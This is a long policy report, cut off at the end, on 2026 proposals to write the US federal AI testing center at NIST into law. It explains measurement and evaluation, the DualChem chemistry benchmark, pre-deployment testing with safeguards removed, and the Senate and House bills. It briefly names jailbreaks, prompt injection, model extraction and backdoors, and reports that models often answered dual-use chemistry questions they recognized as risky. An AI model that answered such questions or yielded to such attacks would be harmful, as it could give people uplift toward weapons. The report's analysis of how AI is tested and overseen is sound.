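# Proposals for a US Federal Institute for AI Safety Measurement and Evaluation Standards

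## The federal AI testing center and what measurement science means

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is a small US government office that tests advanced artificial intelligence models, sometimes before their developers release them. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement agency of the Commerce Department. The Biden administration created the office in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute (AISI), and the Trump administration has renamed it twice. Its official name is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but bills that predate the change call it CAISI.

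As of early December 2026, no statute establishes the center. Members of Congress, think tanks and companies have proposed rival plans to write it into law, enlarge it, replace it or give its work to someone else. Most of these plans assume that someone can measure the risk of an AI model well enough to act on the result. Whether that is true depends partly on what "measure" means, and NIST defines it more strictly than most.

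### What NIST does

NIST supplies reference points against which laboratories and manufacturers check themselves. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page that the agency updated in September 2026, lists services including calibration, standard reference materials, time services, laboratory accreditation and an office of weights and measures. With reference materials, for example, NIST determines what a sample contains, and a laboratory then runs the sample through its own instrument. If the reading differs from NIST's, the laboratory knows that its instrument is inaccurate without NIST having to inspect it.

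NIST is a non-regulatory agency, which roughly means that it cannot fine a company or forbid a sale. A company that ignores a NIST guideline breaks no law unless a statute, a regulator's rule or a contract has made the guideline binding. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes how researchers at the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash cars with dummies inside, analyze the data, share it with the public and then prescribe national standards. NIST can also run tests, analyze the data and publish it, but it cannot prescribe standards.

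Other parts of government can use NIST's results to take the last step. Rep. Jay Obernolte, the California Republican behind the main House bill on the center, told a hearing in early 2026 that its evaluations are essential to "a regulatory toolbox for our sectoral regulators", according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. Sectoral regulators each oversee one field, as the Food and Drug Administration oversees medicines. Buyers have a similar power through their contracts. NIST lists an agreement with the General Services Administration under which the center supports evaluation of AI during federal procurement.

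### Measurement, benchmark, evaluation, standard, certification

These five words recur in the proposals, and people use them loosely. DualChem, a chemistry test from October 2026, helps show how they differ. The company Scale AI developed it with the center under a research agreement announced in February 2025. It covers dual-use chemistry, meaning knowledge that can serve good or bad ends, such as a procedure that may yield either a useful material or a dangerous one.

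A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Experts curated DualChem's 600 questions and PhD-level evaluators reviewed them, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Scale has kept the questions out of general circulation. A model that was trained on a question may recall the answer, which makes its score a poor measure of its ability in chemistry. NIST takes the same precaution in an evaluation platform of its own, which grades models on exclusive data, as Kelley (2026) reported in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*.

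A measurement assigns a number to a defined quantity and states how far off the number may be. Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models (the most capable general-purpose ones) on DualChem. They were generally about 50% accurate, and the best reached about 67%. If the 600 questions are a random sample from a much larger pool of similar questions, the standard error of the best score is √(0.67 × 0.33 / 600), or about 1.9 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval from roughly 63% to 71%. With that much uncertainty, a buyer should not give much weight to a two-point gap between two models.

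Much depends on that supposition, though, and experts picked the questions instead of sampling them at random. According to NIST's summary, NIST AI 800-3, one of the agency's papers on testing language models, argues that such tests are more statistically valid when evaluators explicitly adopt a statistical model for analyzing the results. This is a typical concern of measurement science, also called metrology, the study of how to define a quantity, measure it repeatably and state the uncertainty of the result.

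An evaluation is the whole structured test, and the benchmark is one part of it. The tester must also decide which version of the model to use, whether its safeguards are on, what tools it may use, how many attempts it gets, and what question the test is meant to answer. Security officials usually want to know about uplift, which is how much a model helps a person beyond what that person already knows. A benchmark score of 67% does not measure this. A model might correctly answer questions that a novice could have looked up, or it might fail most questions and still supply the one step the novice was missing. A more direct evaluation would give the model to some novices and only ordinary sources to others, then compare how they do.

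Scale also used the same 600 questions to examine safeguards. It found that models which recognized a question as potentially dual-use still answered it in most cases, which a tester could not have guessed from the accuracy figure.

A standard is an agreed specification of how to do something or of how good is good enough. A standard for chemistry testing might require testers to keep their questions secret, run the model with and without safeguards, and report an uncertainty interval with every score. NIST has not yet set a standard for evaluating uplift. On November 24, 2026, it issued *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a call for comments on a first public draft of guidance. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the administration's new term for AI.) Comments are due by February 22, 2027, and the final version will be voluntary.

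A certification is a statement by a recognized body that a particular product meets a particular standard. DualChem does not provide one. Somebody would first have to choose a passing mark, and Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that analysis of the results and policy decisions belong to the government. NIST's laboratory accreditation also differs from certification, because it attests to a laboratory's competence, and the laboratory's customers may still fail their tests. The difference will matter for plans that rely on private auditors. It also matters for reading the news, since a model that has "gone through government testing" has been evaluated but not certified.

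### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The early institute depended on voluntary cooperation. Under President Biden, leading AI companies agreed to share details of their models with the new office and to follow the administration's guidelines for tests and transparency reports. In August 2024 the institute announced research and testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, the developers of ChatGPT and Claude. It also worked with the UK AI Safety Institute to test models before deployment.

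In November 2024 the institute set up the TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) Taskforce to bring in expertise from other departments. NIST is a measurement agency and employs few people who know how to build a nerve agent or a nuclear weapon, while other departments employ many. The taskforce's members include the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health, according to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, a 2026 article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The article incorrectly describes the taskforce as new.

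Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into CAISI in June 2025. The office stayed inside NIST, as the agency's own slides from that month, NIST (2025), confirm, and became industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing and collaborative research on commercial AI. Its task list, which NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still gives in substance, has six parts:

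- develop security guidelines with the rest of NIST, and help industry to develop voluntary standards;
- make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security;
- assess American and adversary AI systems, the adoption of foreign systems and the state of international competition;
- look for security flaws and malign foreign influence in adversaries' systems, including backdoors (hidden ways in);
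- coordinate evaluation methods with the defense, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies;
- represent US interests abroad, against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

Accounts differ on how much of this was new. Administration officials said that dropping "safety" from the name reflected a turn toward innovation and standards. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, described the change as a continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name. The task list partly supports both views. The center still tests for dangerous capabilities, but with a narrower focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Its work on foreign competitors and foreign regulators gives it a national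 advocacy role that fits a little awkwardly with neutral measurement.

The center's work expanded a month later, when the White House released America's AI Action Plan on July 23, 2025. The plan recommends more than 90 federal actions. Over 25 of them name NIST, including one to support the science of measuring and evaluating AI models, according to NIST's *Artificial intelligence update VCAT March 2026* (2026). Under the plan, CAISI would evaluate frontier systems for national-security risks in partnership with their developers, and assess foreign models for possible security flaws or Chinese government influence. The plan also called for guidance to help federal agencies test AI for their own purposes. As a policy document, it gave the center instructions but no legal powers.

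CAISI has followed the plan fairly closely. It published evaluations of several models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and signed a research agreement with the nonprofit OpenMined. NIST also issued AI 800-4, a paper on the problems of monitoring deployed AI systems. On May 5, 2026, the center announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google Microsoft and xAI* reported that the older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic remained, but that the center had renegotiated them to reflect Trump administration priorities.

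### What happens in a pre-deployment evaluation

A pre-deployment evaluation is a test of a model that is not yet available to the public. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* gives the fullest official account of how these evaluations work under the agreements, though it is short. The developer provides the unreleased model, often with safeguards reduced or removed, and evaluators examine its capabilities in areas relevant to national security. Staff from other agencies may take part, the TRAINS Taskforce gives regular feedback, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. The center can also reassess the model after release.

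Removing the safeguards lets testers first measure the model's underlying capability. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, so a tester who asks for help with a weapon and gets a refusal learns very little about what the model knows. That knowledge matters because users sometimes find ways around safeguards, and thieves who obtained a copy of the model could strip them out. A second test, on the version that the company means to sell, checks whether the safeguards hold.

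By May 2026 the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. The figure does not show how many of these took place before release.

Outsiders know much less about the terms. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* reports that the administration did not disclose the details of its agreements or any controls it expected to impose based on the results, and that the taskforce did not disclose its benchmarks. NIST's announcement includes no minimum testing period, no definition of a failing result, no commitment to publish and no requirement that a company delay a release. It refers to "voluntary product improvements", which suggests that the center tells a developer what it found and the developer decides what to do.

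The closest the public can get to seeing the center's methods is through its evaluations of models it could test without an agreement. One is DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. CAISI ranked its capabilities on nine widely used public benchmarks, covering cybersecurity, coding, mathematics, natural sciences and abstract reasoning, plus an internal test called PortBench, in which a model ports command-line tools from one programming language to another. These tests compare general ability and give little idea of how the center would test whether a model helps with a pathogen.

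Some of this secrecy has an obvious reason, since a detailed account of how a model was tested for weapons knowledge could help someone build a weapon. But the government could disclose how long it gets to test a model, or who hears about a bad result, without creating that risk.

### An office without a statute

Unlike NIST, CAISI is not based on an act of Congress. A commerce secretary created the center's present form by announcement, and a later secretary could undo it the same way. The events of 2026 give a fair idea of what this means in practice.

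The center's name changed again after President Trump issued an executive order on September 29 telling federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The legal definition of AI did not change, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. The center's leadership has also changed repeatedly. In April the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported.

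Authority over the center shifted too. Lutnick had invited two White House officials, science adviser Michael Kratsios and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, to co-manage it. By October the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing a report by The Information. In November the Associated Press, citing two former officials, reported that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politics could alter or mute the center's findings, while others think that closeness to the president could bring it more prominence and money.

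Publication is the most serious case, because outsiders can't easily check a measurement they can't see. In June Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios about reports that the center had orders to stop publishing its findings on frontier models, and urged them to let the research appear (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). By November, ABC News was carrying the Associated Press's statement that the center had stopped publishing its research. That seems a little too strong, because the center's own page carries an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on June 16, and the draft guidance on uplift, which covers method, appeared in late November.

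An administration could also close the center without a vote in Congress. The nearest thing to legal protection is the center's fiscal 2026 appropriation, but Congress provided "up to" $10 million, which sets a maximum but no minimum.

A statute would partly change this. Obernolte's bill, H.R. 9363 (House Science Committee, 2026), would require the Commerce Department to appoint a qualified director within three months and would list the center's duties. An administration would then need a new law to abolish the center. It could still choose a weak director or neglect the duties, but Congress could hold it to the text of the law.

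An authorization is a law that creates a program and permits a level of funding. The money itself comes from a separate law, called an appropriation, normally for one year at a time. CAISI has been funded through appropriations without an authorization of its own. H.R. 9363 would authorize $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 through 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). If the bill became law, the center would receive none of that money until Congress also passed an appropriation, which could be smaller. Headlines about what a bill "gives" an agency usually use the authorized amount.

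The House Science Committee approved H.R. 9363 unanimously on June 25, 2026, but a committee vote is an early step. Both chambers must pass the bill in the same form, and the president must sign it or Congress must override a veto. Any bill that has not become law when the 119th Congress ends on January 3, 2027, lapses. Sponsors can reintroduce it under a new number, but the committee process starts over. The Future of AI Innovation Act has already lapsed once. Senators Maria Cantwell and Todd Young introduced it in 2024 and the Senate Commerce Committee advanced it, but it was left out of the annual defense bill after a few Republicans objected. The senators reintroduced it in 2026, as Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* recounts.

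Supporters of making the center permanent do not all agree on what it should do. At the hearing where Obernolte praised its model evaluations, Kratsios also supported putting it into law, but wanted it to "focus on what NIST is really good at", by which he meant standards.

The mildest proposal would make CAISI permanent at NIST and keep its standards voluntary. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* goes further, proposing a much enlarged "CAISI+" in the Commerce Department with high-security computing facilities. Other plans call for testbeds and assurance guidelines that would need no new institute, or for private auditors licensed by a federal office. Some people want the government to be able to block a model that fails its tests. The White House has moved toward running more of the testing with the security agencies, and in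 a June 2026 order it asks developers for a month of early access to advanced models, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* opposes a federal testing body. It accepts that a common set of tests would be useful but would leave the market to produce them, arguing that compulsory government tests would slow American developers and could help established companies shut out open-source rivals.

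## Making the NIST center permanent with voluntary standards

The mildest proposal would write the center into law and let it test models, publish methods and offer advice, but would not require companies to hand over models or follow guidelines. Two bills in the current Congress take this approach. The Future of AI Innovation Act (S. 3952), from Senators Todd Young and Maria Cantwell, focuses on standards, while Obernolte's AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) focuses on measuring security risks. As of early December 2026, neither bill appears to have passed either chamber.

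### The case for a center that cannot compel

Both industry and safety groups backed S. 3952 when the senators introduced it on February 26, 2026. *Future of AI Innovation* (2026), a collection of endorsements published by Senator Todd Young's office, includes statements from the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), a trade group, and from the Alliance for Secure AI and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which both campaign for stronger safeguards.

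Supporters give somewhat different reasons for making the center permanent. Paul Lekas of SIIA pointed to the "singular convening power of the U.S. government". The idea is roughly that a developer can test its own models but can't get its rivals, their customers and university researchers to agree on one test. NIST has a better chance because it neither competes with nor regulates any of them. Companies may well adopt a common test without legal pressure, because a hospital could use it to compare two models on the same scale and a developer would not have to run a different test for each customer.

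Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI argued that American leadership in AI "means nothing if the models we develop can't be trusted". In the Office of Senator Todd Young's *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act* (2026), Cantwell similarly presented the center and its testbeds as help for companies and consumers who want to use AI safely. On this view, safety testing serves the industry, and requiring it would add little because buyers will avoid products that nobody can vouch for.

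Austin Carson, who runs the nonprofit SeedAI, argued for making the center permanent. He called the foundation of American AI leadership "institutional, not just industrial", and expected the links between government, industry and researchers to compound over decades. The events of 2026 lend his argument some support. Test methods, secure facilities and working relationships take years to build, which is difficult for an office that keeps losing its directors and that a commerce secretary could close by announcement.

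The bills' confidentiality clauses imply another argument, which the sponsors do not state, that developers will be more open with a center that cannot punish them. If a developer found that its unreleased model gave real help with a pathogen, and telling the government could bring a fine or a ban, its lawyers would probably advise it to disclose as little as the law allows. Five leading developers have signed testing agreements that no law required, which supports the argument up to a point. But those companies are on good terms with the government, so their agreements are weak evidence of what a company would do if it had something to hide.

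Finally, someone has to develop test methods before Congress can usefully require them. NIST's guidance on measuring uplift, for example, is still a first draft, so a law requiring every model to pass an uplift test in 2027 would have no settled test to refer to. A voluntary center can start developing the methods before Congress agrees on who should enforce them. This is probably the best argument for the center, because it holds whatever Congress later decides about enforcement.

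### What the Future of AI Innovation Act would do

The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) would give NIST's director 90 days to establish the center. Its mission would be to help companies and agencies develop "voluntary best practices for the robust assessment" of AI systems. The bill lists seventeen functions for the center, most of which concern testing and security. Others include listing occupations that need training and studying how AI could help the government fight fraud.

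The center would mostly contribute to standards that others write. The bill refers to "consensus-based" technical standards, which companies, researchers and other interested parties negotiate in a standards body. These could cover the computing infrastructure for training and running AI, training and evaluation data, models (including partially trained ones), and tests in which a human takes part. Testing partially trained models could be useful, if the developer invites it, because finding a dangerous capability halfway through training gives the developer more time to respond than finding it a week before release.

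**Evaluation tools.** The center would catalog the metrics and methods that industry and academia already use, test whether they work, and document tools for assessing reliability, accuracy and robustness. Testing the existing metrics and methods is the task closest to measurement science. For DualChem, it might mean running a controlled trial to check whether models with higher scores give novices more help. The center would also produce resources for agencies that want to run their own evaluations, support red-teaming (structured attacks on a system to find its weaknesses), and build up blue-teaming, in which reviewers look for security flaws and suggest fixes.

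When assessing a system, the center could use only public or volunteered information. It could test an open-weight model without the developer's consent, and a closed model through the public version available to any customer. To test an unreleased model, or one with its safeguards removed, it would need the developer's consent.

**Testbeds.** Within a year, NIST and the Energy Department would have to set up a joint testbed program, in coordination with the National Science Foundation. It would draw on the Energy Department's national laboratories, which have large computers and, in some cases, long experience with nuclear weapons. The program would give priority to security flaws, with attention to autonomous hacking, threats to critical infrastructure, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards. It could use classified testbeds where necessary. Officials would also have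 to consider models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Even without conversational ability, such models might help someone design a dangerous virus.

Under part of the program, vendors could voluntarily submit foundation models (models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) for testing, along with robots and software agents built on such models. The program would also have to look for ways to make tests cheaper and, where practicable, offer versions that need little computing power, which would matter most to small developers.

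The program would end after seven years, with a formal evaluation no later than three years after it starts. Its success would be measured by how well it encouraged partnerships and by its effect on the integration and use of AI. Nobody would have to check whether its tests had found dangerous capabilities or predicted failures in service, so the program could score well even if its tests were poor.

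The bill would require NIST to form a consortium of developers, users, evaluators, academics, federal laboratories and civil society groups within 180 days, and to consult it at least quarterly. NIST already runs an AI consortium, of which SIIA is a member, so this would mainly make an existing practice mandatory. Companies whose products the center will test would help shape the tests. They know the technology best and are more likely to use methods they helped write, but they also have an interest in tests they can pass. The bill's main check on that interest is an annual report to Congress on what the members contributed.

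**Confidential submissions.** A company could mark material as confidential, which would exempt it from public records requests under the Freedom of Information Act. The company would decide what counts as confidential, and the bill has no procedure for challenging that decision. Only the company and the center could see the material. The center could release anonymous, aggregated results, but there are so few frontier developers that an informed reader might often guess whose model did badly.

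The restriction on access could also hinder testing. The center relies on weapons experts from other departments, but S. 3952, read literally, would bar them from seeing a developer's confidential material unless the developer gave it to them separately. The problem is worse for the testbed program, which the Energy Department would help run even though only the company and NIST could see confidential content. This seems more likely to be an oversight than a policy, and Congress could fix it with a few words.

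NIST and the Energy Department would lead American work on international AI standards, and NIST would seek alliances with "like-minded governments". The aims are to have foreign standards bodies adopt American standards, to share research and to counter the influence of adversaries. China could not join until the US Trade Representative determined that it had kept the commitments it made when it entered the World Trade Organization. Four senior officials would then have to justify the cooperation to Congress.

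Tsalidis and Klein (2024), in *How Does FAIIA Compare to AIARA?*, objected to the same restriction in the 2024 version of the bill. Writing for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from AI, they accepted the security concern but warned that the exclusion could block technical cooperation on safety standards with a major AI developer. They wanted the institute's head to decide when such talks were safe and useful. But the restriction applies only to alliances between governments. The bill expressly leaves American companies free to take part in international standards bodies, including those with Chinese members.

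### What changed with the move from "safety" to "standards and innovation"

The 2024 version (S. 4178) came closer to passing than the current bill, S. 3952, has. The Senate Commerce Committee approved it by voice vote on July 31, 2024, but it didn't reach the Senate's calendar until December 18, according to FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page, *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024). That left 16 days before the end of the Congress. In early September 2026, another tracking page, PRIA's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), still listed S. 3952 as introduced, and there is no sign that the Commerce Committee has marked it up (debated, amended and voted on it) since.

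The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024), in the substitute text that Cantwell and Young offered in committee, would have created an "Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute". Young's office explained that the new version reflects President Trump's AI Action Plan and the Commerce Department's "pro-innovation rebranding" of the office. Despite the new name, the two texts are very similar. Apart from the name of the body, they share the same mission sentence, and both state that the law gives NIST's director no new enforcement power. In the 2024 section on the institute, the word "safety" appears only in the institute's name, so deleting it removed no duties.

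The 2024 list of seven functions grew to seventeen. The first function's aim changed from "reliable and secure" AI to "secure" AI, with a new instruction to "measure and improve" it. One addition is clearly a safety task: the center would examine safeguards against the use of AI to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. Others have little to do with testing, such as studying weak points in the supply of computer chips or identifying techniques "to promote the development of artificial intelligence". Some additions may also date from 2024, because the committee amended the substitute before reporting it. Tsalidis and Klein trace the restriction on China, for example, to an amendment by Senator Budd.

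The most likely drawback of the change is therefore a loss of focus. A small center with seventeen functions has to neglect some of them, and its leaders could comply with the law while spending their time on occupations and supply chains. Unlike the 2024 substitute, the 2026 text would also bar organizations controlled or influenced by certain foreign governments, including China's, from using the center's resources.

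Tsalidis and Klein preferred "safety" in the name partly because similar bodies abroad used it. That reason has weakened, since Britain now calls its own body the AI Security Institute. Their criticism that the 2024 substitute did not specify who would lead the institute still applies to S. 3952. The bill mentions a director of the center once, in a passage about the Energy Department's money, but never creates the post or sets qualifications for it. This is a serious gap for an office that lost two directors in the first seven months of 2026.

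### The House bill and its duty to measure risk

H.R. 9363 does create the post. The version dated June 16, just before the committee vote (U.S. House of Representatives, *AI Security and Innovation Act*, 2026), differs substantially from S. 3952 despite their similar titles. The Senate bill's center would help others assess AI systems, while the House bill's center would have to "measure risks" itself, including risks to national and economic security.

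This duty is demanding because the bill does not define a unit, a method or an acceptable error. It also does not define economic security, which could cover an AI-assisted attack on banks, American dependence on a Chinese model, and possibly large job losses. The director would therefore have wide discretion over what the center measures. The director would also have 180 days to define "covered frontier system", the class of models that gets most of the attention, and would have to base the definition on capabilities and requirements. The center would run a research program to benchmark what AI systems can and cannot do over time.

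Evaluations would work much as they do now. Developers could make voluntary agreements with the center, which could then run classified and unclassified tests for cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The center would also assess models from foreign adversaries and compare their capabilities with those of American models. It would work on defenses against attacks on AI systems, including jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in material a model reads) and model extraction (copying a model's abilities by collecting its answers).

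The center would support NIST's laboratories on standards and would have to consult AI developers before publishing any guideline. It would also gain more direct access to the White House, because its director would have a place in any interagency process on AI policy that the Executive Office of the President convenes and could send assessments directly to the National Security Council. This would give the center some influence without enforcement power, since it could not stop a release but could warn officials who might have other means of doing so.

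The bill would not settle the dispute over publication, however. Under it, the director "may" publish evaluations but does not have to, so an order to stop publishing them, like the one Senator Budd complained about in June, would be lawful.

Its confidentiality clause also differs from the Senate's. Information from a developer would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests, and the center could publish it only with the developer's consent. The clause does not stop the center from sharing the information with other agencies, so it would not shut out weapons experts. But no federal, state, local or tribal government could use the information to regulate the developer's related activities.

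That last restriction is hard to reconcile with Obernolte's description of the center's evaluations as part of a toolbox for sectoral regulators. Suppose a developer gives the center an unreleased medical model, and tests show that it often gets drug doses wrong. The Food and Drug Administration would have an obvious use for that result. But the bill does not say whether a test result counts as information the developer "provided" or as something the center produced, so it is unclear whether the agency could act on it. A cautious agency might repeat the test on the commercial version. Removing the restriction would help regulators but give developers a reason to avoid the center.

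The bill would rename the center the Center for AI Security and Innovation, keeping the initials but replacing "standards" with "security". The new name describes the bill fairly accurately, although the bill's clerical section still uses the old one. The House and Senate sponsors could not have anticipated the administration's switch to "super intelligence" in September, and either bill would restore "AI" or "artificial intelligence" to the center's title.

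The section of H.R. 9363 that creates the center would expire five years after enactment, so the bill would not make the center permanent. S. 3952 sets end dates for its testbed program and prize competitions, but not for the center. If the president signed the House bill in December 2026, the center would lose its legal basis in December 2031, less than three months into the last fiscal year for which the bill authorizes money. A sunset would force Congress to revisit a fast-moving subject. But the confidentiality protections would expire along with the center, and the bill does not state what would then happen to material that companies had already submitted. A developer might therefore reasonably hesitate to share sensitive material in the fourth year.

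The House Science Committee voted unanimously for the bill on June 25, and the bill's seven cosponsors include two Democrats, Valerie Foushee and Lori Trahan. The committee reached agreement partly by postponing the harder questions of funding and hiring. Roll Call reported that Obernolte withdrew an amendment on each until the bill was closer to a vote by the full House. In late August, PRIA's *AI Security and Innovation Act* page still listed the bill as in committee.

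H.R. 9363 draws on the AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024 (H.R. 9497). The new bill's main section keeps the heading "Artificial Intelligence Advancement and Reliability", and the center would occupy the same section number in the same law. The earlier bill, which lapsed with the last Congress, would have created a center to advance the measurement science of AI reliability, robustness, resilience, security and safety. That center would first have worked out how to measure, whereas the 2026 bill also requires the center to take measurements. Tsalidis and Klein preferred the earlier bill to its Senate counterpart in some respects, because its more direct wording would have let the center lead on standards and it required a report to Congress on the center's whole budget. They preferred the Senate bill's deadline, fuller approach to evaluation and more detailed list of things to test,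 but found the language on testing too indirect in both bills.

A third bill in the present Congress would also establish the center. The American Leadership in AI Act (H.R. 8516), with five sponsors, combines it with a shared research computing program, protection for whistleblowers, measures against deepfakes and much else. The House referred it to seven committees on April 27, 2026, the last action in BillTrack50's *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026), another tracking page. Large packages like this rarely move whole. Two of its subjects, the research computing program and the voluntary tracking of AI vulnerabilities, appeared in separate bills that the Science Committee approved on the same day as H.R. 9363, which suggests that the House prefers to pass the pieces. (Obernolte and Trahan also put a section on the center in their Great American AI Act, a broader discussion draft from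 June.)

### The objection that companies can walk away

A developer can ignore a voluntary guideline. It can also decline to sign a testing agreement, sign one but submit only the models it expects to do well, or leave when the results become embarrassing. Neither bill would prevent any of this, and S. 3952's testbed section explicitly states that it does not require anyone to disclose anything. The companies that volunteer are probably the more careful ones, so a center might test most frontier models and still miss the few that most needed testing.

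Tsalidis and Klein warned in 2024 that reliance on voluntary cooperation would probably constrain both the House and Senate versions. This objection gained support after a series of incidents with AI agents in the summer of 2026. On September 16, a coalition of advocacy groups wrote to Senate leaders that voluntary commitments by AI laboratories "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". The letter (ARI, 2026) calls for binding, government-set standards with mandatory independent audits. Its signatories include the Alliance for Secure AI and ARI, which had both endorsed S. 3952 seven months earlier. Some of the bill's supporters therefore do not regard it as enough, though they can still want the center alongside rules that it cannot supply alone.

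The sponsors have not answered the objection directly. In their February statements, Young and Cantwell present voluntary cooperation as an advantage and do not discuss companies that refuse it. Their implied answer is that companies will follow standards they helped to write and will share information that the law protects. That is plausible for standards that make products easier to sell, but less convincing where caution costs money, for instance when a test result suggests delaying a release by six months and a rival is about to release a similar model.

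H.R. 9363 would require the center to assess whether frontier developers are adopting its standards and what stands in the way. If adoption were poor, Congress would have evidence for making the standards compulsory, and the five-year sunset would give it an occasion to do so. But the required annual report to Congress need not include these findings, so an administration could withhold them. Adding a line to the reporting section requiring them would solve this.

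Cantwell has since gone well beyond her bill. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026), published on October 7, calls for enforceable safety standards from NIST. Developers could not release a covered model until an independent audit confirmed that it met them. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) described the framework as an evolution of her earlier work and reported that a committee aide mentioned possible civil or criminal penalties. The framework has no legislative text yet, and Cantwell is not part of the negotiations over the AI bill that Senate Majority Leader John Thune is drafting. Even so, it is hard to believe that a lead sponsor of the voluntary bill who asks for mandatory audits within eight months still thinks voluntary standards are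 sufficient for the most capable models.

Other members of Congress have moved in the same direction. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious proposals, as of December 4, to create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. A voluntary center would not necessarily obstruct these proposals, since a regulator would need test methods and Cantwell's framework still relies on NIST to write the standards. S. 3952 would leave Congress fairly free to create a regulator later, because it merely declines to add enforcement powers. H.R. 9363 would make that harder, because a later Congress that wanted regulators to act on information developers had shared with the center would first have to repeal the promise under which developers had shared it.

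## Ordering testbeds and assurance guidelines without a new institute

S. 3952 and H.R. 9363 are both built around the center and assign it work. Congress could instead assign specific measurement tasks to existing agencies and leave the center's future for later. Two Senate bills take this approach. The TEST AI Act (S. 1633) would have NIST and the Energy Department build testbeds for AI that federal agencies use. The VET AI Act (S. 2615) would have NIST write voluntary guidelines for checking companies' claims about their AI systems.

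NIST already has the power to do most of this. Under the U.S. Code, its director "may establish testbeds" for AI and may support work on auditing mechanisms and benchmarks. But the director may also choose to do none of it, and the same section authorized funding only through fiscal 2025, when the amount was $93.7 million. The two bills would mostly turn these permissions into requirements with deadlines. The office of Senator Durbin (2025), a sponsor of the TEST AI Act, wrote that the bill would "codify the ongoing collaboration" between NIST and the Energy Department.

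### What the TEST AI Act would order

Senator Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, introduced the bill on May 7, 2025, with two Republicans and two other Democrats. Four of the five sponsors lead the Senate National Labs Caucus and represent states with national laboratories, so their choice of the Energy Department as NIST's partner is unsurprising. The choice also makes technical sense because NIST has the expertise to turn tests into standards and the laboratories have the computers to run those tests.

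The U.S. Congress' *TEST AI Act of 2025* (2025) sets out a pilot program in five steps:

1. Within 180 days of enactment, the Commerce and Energy Departments sign a memorandum giving NIST and other agencies access to the Energy Department's staff, facilities and research programs. The energy secretary determines how much access they need.
2. Within 90 days of the signing, the commerce secretary sets up a working group of up to ten people from the two departments, NIST, companies and universities. Citizens of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran cannot serve.
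3. Within a year of its creation, the group writes a strategy, which the Commerce Department publishes. It identifies the measurement standards the group thinks necessary, a plan for developing them, the systems to start with and the metrics for judging the pilot.
4. Within two years of enactment, NIST and the Energy Department develop testbeds that follow the strategy.
5. Within 180 days of completing the first demonstration, NIST reports to Congress on what it found, what it would change, and what money, staff or legislation it needs.

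If the departments and the working group each use all the time they have, the strategy arrives 635 days after enactment, which leaves only 95 days to build the testbeds. The report could come very late, because its deadline runs from the end of the first demonstration and the bill doesn't say when that demonstration must end.

The strategy must cover eight properties of an AI system: reliability, performance, capability, interpretability, security (including any tendency to leak data), privacy, data bias, and the limits within which people can sensibly use it. Some are harder to measure than others. Testers can count how often a system gets an answer right, but there is no agreed unit for interpretability, which is roughly how well a person can tell why the system produced an answer.

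The pilot has to run in repeated cycles. In each cycle, testers run a system on a testbed, use what they learn to improve their measurement methods, and draft a standard. People from government, industry and academia then review the results. The bill assumes that nobody will define a property like reliability correctly on the first attempt, which seems right.

### How the bill came to cover only federal systems

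The pilot covers AI systems "used by Federal agencies". That would include a commercial chatbot that an agency uses, but not a model that its developer has not yet released.

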